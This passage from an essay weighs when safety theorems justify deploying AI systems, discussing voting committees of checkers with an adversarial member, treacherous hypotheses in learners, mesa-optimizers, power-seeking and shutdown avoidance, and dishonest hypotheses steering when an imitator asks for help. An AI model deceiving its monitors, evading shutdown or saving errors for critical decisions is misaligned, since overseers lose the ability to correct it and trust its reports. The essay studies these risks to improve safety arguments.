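1. The company offers the guarantee as a reason to deploy the system.
2. The guarantee gives such a reason only if its assumptions hold, or nearly hold, in deployment.
3. Designers should expect adversarial components there.
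4. The conclusion does not survive them.

Therefore the guarantee gives the company no reason to deploy the system. The argument is valid if "nearly hold" means "hold closely enough for the conclusion to remain true", so a defender of the guarantee has to deny one of the premises.

The first premise is false of many theorems. A researcher may assume that all the checkers are honest in order to find out how ordinary errors combine, and plan to add a dishonest checker later. The argument doesn't apply to that researcher, who hasn't asked anyone to deploy anything. But the company can't use this defence, because it is citing the theorem for a purpose the researcher never proposed.

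The first of two good objections to the second premise is that a proof with a false assumption can still be good evidence. A participant in an online discussion of theorems gave the example of a proof that some software accepts correction in a world that obeys Newton's laws. Those laws are nearly true in our world, so depending on the details, the proof might still be strong evidence about the software here. It is harder to say what "nearly honest" would mean. A checker that votes honestly on all but one action in a million is nearly honest by count, but the exception may be the command that gives an attacker control of the servers. Abram Demski argues in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that rare prediction errors that do little harm when they fall at random can be catastrophic when an adversary selects them.

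The other objection is that a separate safeguard may cover the gap. With one adversarial checker and two honest ones, the committee approves a bad action with probability 0.0199. Suppose that a second mechanism limits what any approved command can do, and that it fails to contain one in 100 of the bad commands that reach it. Then the chance that a bad command does harm is

0.0199 × 0.01 = 0.000199

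This is lower than the figure the company advertised, even though one of its checkers is dishonest, so the company may have a good case for deployment. But that case depends on the calculation for a committee with one adversary and on the evidence for the second mechanism, not on the theorem about three honest checkers. The second mechanism also has to work against the same adversary. If it is another copy of the dishonest model, it may contain none of the harm, and the chance of harm would then return to 0.0199.

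### Whether to expect an adversary

The third premise is the most open to dispute. In a forum post defending theorems in AI safety, one writer doubted whether safety properties need to withstand a hostile system at all. If a system is trying to break its own safety properties, the writer argued, then somebody has already designed an unsafe system.

That is true, but designers want a guarantee partly to learn whether they have done so. If the proof assumes that no component is hostile, it assumes much of what they wanted to find out. The point also doesn't apply to attackers outside the system.

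A stronger reply is that the threat may not exist in a narrow use. A small network that reads postcodes on envelopes seems very unlikely to contain anything with plans of its own. Demski asks, without answering, whether some tasks are so much simpler than the whole world that we could confidently rule out deception in any simple model that performs them. For richer tasks, he thinks nobody has such an argument, and he goes through the obvious candidates.

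A learner's strong preference for short hypotheses may not rule out treacherous ones. A treacherous hypothesis must describe a goal and a way of planning as well as predict the data, which might make it longer than an honest one. But if the data concern people, as ordinary text does, an honest hypothesis already has to describe goals and planning to predict what people write, and the treacherous hypothesis can use the same description. It may even be possible to turn any honest hypothesis into a treacherous one by adding a little code. If the addition took ten bits, and each extra bit halved a hypothesis's starting probability, the treacherous version would start out about 1,000 times less probable than the honest one. Designers could not treat the treacherous version as impossible, particularly if there were many such versions.

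Penalising slow hypotheses doesn't clearly help either. A limit on running time rules out some elaborate calculations, but many sophisticated methods are fast. And a hypothesis that needs a long calculation before it can do harm can spread the work out. A system that controls traffic for years could do a little of the calculation every day without exceeding any limit on the time per decision.

So anyone defending a narrow use has to argue from the particular task. For the postcode reader, that argument may well succeed, at least against hostile hypotheses inside the system. But someone might still tamper with its training data or print envelopes designed to fool it, and the defender would need to explain why nobody would bother or why it wouldn't matter if they did.

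The premise doesn't require adversaries to be likely. Suppose the company is 99% sure that all three checkers are honest and thinks that, if it is wrong, exactly one is adversarial. The chance that a bad action gets through is

0.99 × 0.000298 + 0.01 × 0.0199 ≈ 0.00049

which is less than twice the advertised figure. But if the checkers are three copies of one model, they would all be adversarial together, and the same 1% doubt raises the chance to just over 1%, about 35 times the advertised figure. The doubt is tolerable for some purposes in the first committee and ruins the guarantee in the second. Both figures also assume that bad actions arrive at random.

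### Whether the theorem extends

A defender can also deny the fourth premise, by showing that the conclusion or something close to it does survive. Suppose the company uses five checkers and requires three approvals. If one checker always approves bad actions and the other four are honest and independent, a bad action goes ahead when at least two of the four err:

6(0.01²)(0.99²) + 4(0.01³)(0.99) + 0.01⁴ ≈ 0.00059

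This is about twice the original figure, so a slightly larger committee can tolerate a dishonest member with a modest downside. A critic would have been wrong to conclude that voting is useless against adversaries.

The original theorem still doesn't justify deployment. The company would be relying on a new theorem, which assumes that at most one checker in five is adversarial, and would have to defend that assumption. It would also need a proof of the new theorem, since an author's expectation that a proof will extend is only a reason to try extending it.

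If all four premises hold despite these objections, the company should not rely on the guarantee. This conclusion does not settle whether the system is dangerous, whether the company has other evidence that it is safe, or whether researchers should keep working on theorems like this one.

### The dispute over idealised theory

Some critics think researchers should stop working on such theorems, because they can draw the wrong lessons from an idealised model. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, made this objection to Turner in an online exchange about the theory behind the power-seeking theorems. Ngo argued that it is misguided to think about optimal policies at all. He gave the example of a human optimal for reproduction, who would probably be born knowing an enormous amount about the world. We learn nothing useful from this about how people behave or how to change their behaviour.

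Turner replied that optimal agents are a simplified version of the problem, and he compared the theory to physics that treats a cow as a sphere. He thought it was better to start with the spherical cow, and then consider which differences from a real cow are important enough to model, than to forbid people to think about it. He also thought that someone who cannot explain how optimal agents behave will have even more trouble explaining agents that are slightly less than optimal.

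Ngo answered that the theory describes a different phenomenon that looks like an intelligent agent in very simple cases, rather than a simplified version of one. In his version of the comparison, the modeller could make the cow spherical only by giving it infinite mass, and the cow appears to roll downhill because it is swallowing the hill. An optimal policy for a small problem is a table that lists the best action in every situation, which Ngo calls a cheat sheet rather than skill.

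A table that stores a response to every possible sequence of 20 yes-or-no observations needs about a million entries, which a computer can hold easily. For 100 observations it needs about 10³⁰, far more than any computer can hold. Any system that handles the longer sequences must find some structure in them and will get some cases wrong. A theorem about the table might be of little help in identifying those cases.

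Ngo added that he could make useful claims about AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game *StarCraft*, while knowing almost nothing about the optimal way to play. Turner countered that he could not predict how the chess champion Garry Kasparov would open a game, but was confident that Kasparov would not let him win in two moves. Similarly, if even we can see that an agent would do better by avoiding shutdown, a more intelligent agent with the same goal will probably see it too.

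Turner and Tadepalli's later theorem about retargetable agents covers many agents that are not optimal. It supports Turner on one point, since they could drop the assumption of optimality and still find the same tendency. But Ngo also objected that the goals an agent learns may be very different from the reward function used to train it. Training might easily produce agents that follow rules, and only rarely agents that plan for outcomes. Turner agreed at the time that this was important, and he later came to share Ngo's view of optimal policies too. The theorem doesn't show which goals training produces.

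Both of them were arguing about the theory as a guide to research. A theory is useful for that purpose if researchers can make the model more realistic and still learn something from it. Researchers usually can't know this in advance. It is a good sign if an author can name the next complication to add, and a bad sign if the proof depends on something no real system could approach, such as a table with 10³⁰ entries.

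Kosoy has defended theory against a broader version of the complaint. A critic in another discussion thought that any plan to prove that a large model accepts correction is doomed, because realistic assumptions about, for example, biased humans are so hard to state, and that proofs about simpler systems cannot give reliable guarantees about large ones. Kosoy replied that nobody intends to prove theorems about particular sets of training data. She wants a theory based on general assumptions about the world, such as limits on how much computing is possible, and about people, such as that they are approximately rational. She granted that the theory would be only as good as its assumptions, and that an attack it left out could still succeed, but she argued that it would put designers in a much better position than guesswork and intuition would.

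Kosoy described a sequence of work in which such theorems come early. Researchers then combine theory with experiments to get more accurate models. Engineers track how the models differ from reality, make sure that the differences are small enough or irrelevant, and then test the system in many ways. Kosoy thought that she and her critic differed more in degree than in kind. This seems right about deployment, since nobody in her sequence deploys a system based on the early theorem alone.

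The forum post that defended theorems said that any argument for the safety of powerful AI must still hold when systems become more capable, meet conditions unlike their training, and build successors. Experiments on today's systems may not support conclusions about any of these situations. Theorems matter less if developers can try things, see what fails and correct it before the next system arrives. If progress is too sudden for that, developers may have only rigorous arguments to rely on. One reader drew the opposite lesson, that anyone who thinks humanity has only one attempt should look for a way to get more.

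Another reader warned that a careful proof can easily go wrong in practice. In the reader's story, a team proves that its training method produces a safe system, but the proof uses equations that treat training as continuous, while a computer trains in discrete steps. At a critical point, those steps carry the model in a different direction from the one the equations predict, and the system kills everyone.

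An example with one number shows the fault. Suppose that training reduces x in proportion to its size. In the smooth version, an x that starts at 1 shrinks towards zero and never becomes negative. If each step instead subtracts 1.5 times the current value, x goes from 1 to −0.5, then to 0.25, then to −0.125. Both versions approach zero, but if something later in training depends on whether x is positive, a proof based on the smooth version may give the wrong outcome.

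The post's author answered that this would be bad theorem-proving, not a defect of theorems, and that one should start from weak assumptions that are true of our universe and test the results before building on them. The author thought such assumptions aren't hard to choose, and cited the standard mathematical models of computation, which describe real computers well. That is a favourable example, though, and the author conceded that theorems about rational choice, which assume fixed preferences that rank every option, don't apply to human beings. Safety theorems often have to make assumptions about people, and the critics' doubts seem justified there.

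### Refuting an argument for danger

Critics can also attack the assumptions behind arguments that AI is dangerous. For example, several informal stories explain how training might produce mesa-optimizers, which are learned models that themselves search for ways to achieve some goal, possibly one their designers did not intend. In Demski's experience, people who find that a story's assumptions don't hold for some system tend to conclude, wrongly in his view, that the system is safe.

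One person Demski spoke to accepted the comparison between training and evolution, in which selection for reproductive success produced animals with goals of their own, and so expected mesa-optimizers in systems trained to pursue rewards but not in those trained only to predict text. Demski objected that we have little idea when mesa-optimizers arise. The comparison illustrates one way they might arise, and showing that it doesn't fit text prediction doesn't rule out the others.

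He gives a more general reason for concern. A sufficiently rich set of possible models includes some harmful ones, even if they are a tiny fraction of the total. A powerful search keeps only the models that score very well in training, and some harmful models would score that well, so the search might produce one. Showing that a system is safe requires a strong argument against this reasoning, such as a proof that harmful models score worse.

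Refuting an argument for danger or for safety removes a reason to believe its conclusion but does not prove the opposite. The two refutations still affect the decision to deploy a powerful system differently, because the developer needs grounds for thinking the system safe. Refuting a safety proof removes one of those grounds, but refuting an argument for danger does not add one.

Refuting an argument for danger can still reasonably reduce someone's fear. Suppose a person thinks a system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, with two percentage points coming from one particular story. If the story turns out to be impossible and the person learns nothing else, the estimate should fall to roughly 8%. It should fall much further if the story was the only reason for concern. Nobody demands proof that a pocket calculator is safe, because there was never a serious argument that it was dangerous.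 Demski's point therefore depends on some general reason for concern, such as his argument about search. Thorstad's criticism of the power-seeking theorems can be entirely correct without answering that argument.

### What critics and authors should provide

A critic who argues that a result should not be used to justify deployment should show which assumption is at fault, why it fails in the proposed use, and that the conclusion depends on it. Saying that the proof assumes an idealised world shows none of this. The critic could instead say that the proof assumes independent errors, but these three models make the same mistakes, and the failure rate is several times higher as a result. That objection meets all three requirements, and the company can check it.

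The critic needs only a credible doubt about the assumption, not a proof that it is false, provided the doubt is large compared with the failure rate that the company claims. This is because the probability that an assumption is false adds to the bound on failure. The company doesn't have to prove the assumption either. One participant in the discussion of theorems would have been willing to switch on an AI system that was safe if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above two is the sum of two primes) is true, without waiting for a proof. Mathematicians have tested the conjecture on an enormous range of numbers, but testing is less reassuring about a checker, which may behave differently during a test.

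Authors should list their assumptions, including those built into definitions, and say which are favourable and how they intend the result to be used. They should also say how much of the conclusion still holds if an assumption fails, or admit that they don't know. The first theorem on a subject can meet these requirements without being realistic.

Demski recommends "tight" definitions of bad behaviour, which include more than necessary so that ruling out everything they cover certainly rules out what people fear. For example, an author could count every mistake a system makes after training as a failure, whether or not it was deliberate. A proof that the system makes no such mistakes would then rule out treachery without anyone having to define it. But a proof that mistakes are rare would not rule out treachery, because an adversarial system could save its few mistakes for the decisions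 that matter most. Demski suggests giving more weight to errors in important decisions.

People who cite a theorem for a new purpose take on some of these duties. A company that uses a theorem to justify a product, for example, has to show that the theorem's assumptions hold for that product.

The following table sets out how each kind of defect bears on each use of a result:

| Defect | Is it a theorem? | Ground for deployment | Guide to research | Publication |
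|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proof is invalid | No | Refuse | May still be useful | Refuse, or publish only what the proof supports |
| The theorem is overstated | Yes | Accept only for what it proves | Useful once corrected | Ask the author to claim less |
| A favourable assumption fails, and the conclusion with it | Yes | Refuse | Useful if someone can relax the assumption | Publish with the assumption stated |
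| A favourable assumption fails slightly, and a sensitivity bound covers the failure | Yes | Accept with the weaker figure | Useful | Publish with the bound |
| A false assumption is conservative | Yes | Accept | Useful, though a cheaper system might do | Publish |

The original security argument for OAEP had an invalid proof, and its general conclusion was not a theorem. A company that understood the gap in 2000 should not have cited the argument as a reason to use the scheme, but by the end of 2001 it could have cited the repaired proof for RSA-OAEP. The argument was still useful for research, since it led to that proof and to OAEP+. A referee who had noticed the gap in 1994 could have asked Bellare and Rogaway to claim security only against lunchtime attacks. TMLR recommends narrowing claims in this way when they go beyond the evidence.

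The theorem about an imitator that asks when in doubt has a valid proof but relies on a favourable assumption, realizability, which means that the learner's hypotheses include the right one. Cohen suggested that this assumption is realistic for imitation because the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. Demski disagrees, arguing that even if a person had only 100 neurons, each with ten relevantly different settings, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible people to consider, and a learner with fewer hypotheses might omit the right one.

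He also considers a practical substitute, in which developers train a network many times and act only when all the copies agree. If each run had an independent 10% chance of producing an honest network, ten runs would include at least one with probability 65%, and 44 runs with probability 99%. But he expects the runs to be almost entirely correlated, so that if one is dishonest the others probably are too. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance of including an honest network would stay at 10% regardless of the number of runs.

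The theorem therefore doesn't yet justify deploying a powerful imitator. It deserved publication with its assumptions stated, and it has been useful for research, since objections to it led Kosoy to an algorithm that needs fewer queries. Demski's most serious objection would apply even if realizability held. Dishonest hypotheses can't control the imitator's actions, but by disagreeing they can control when it stops to ask for help. In a self-driving car, they could make it stop for help just when it has to swerve.
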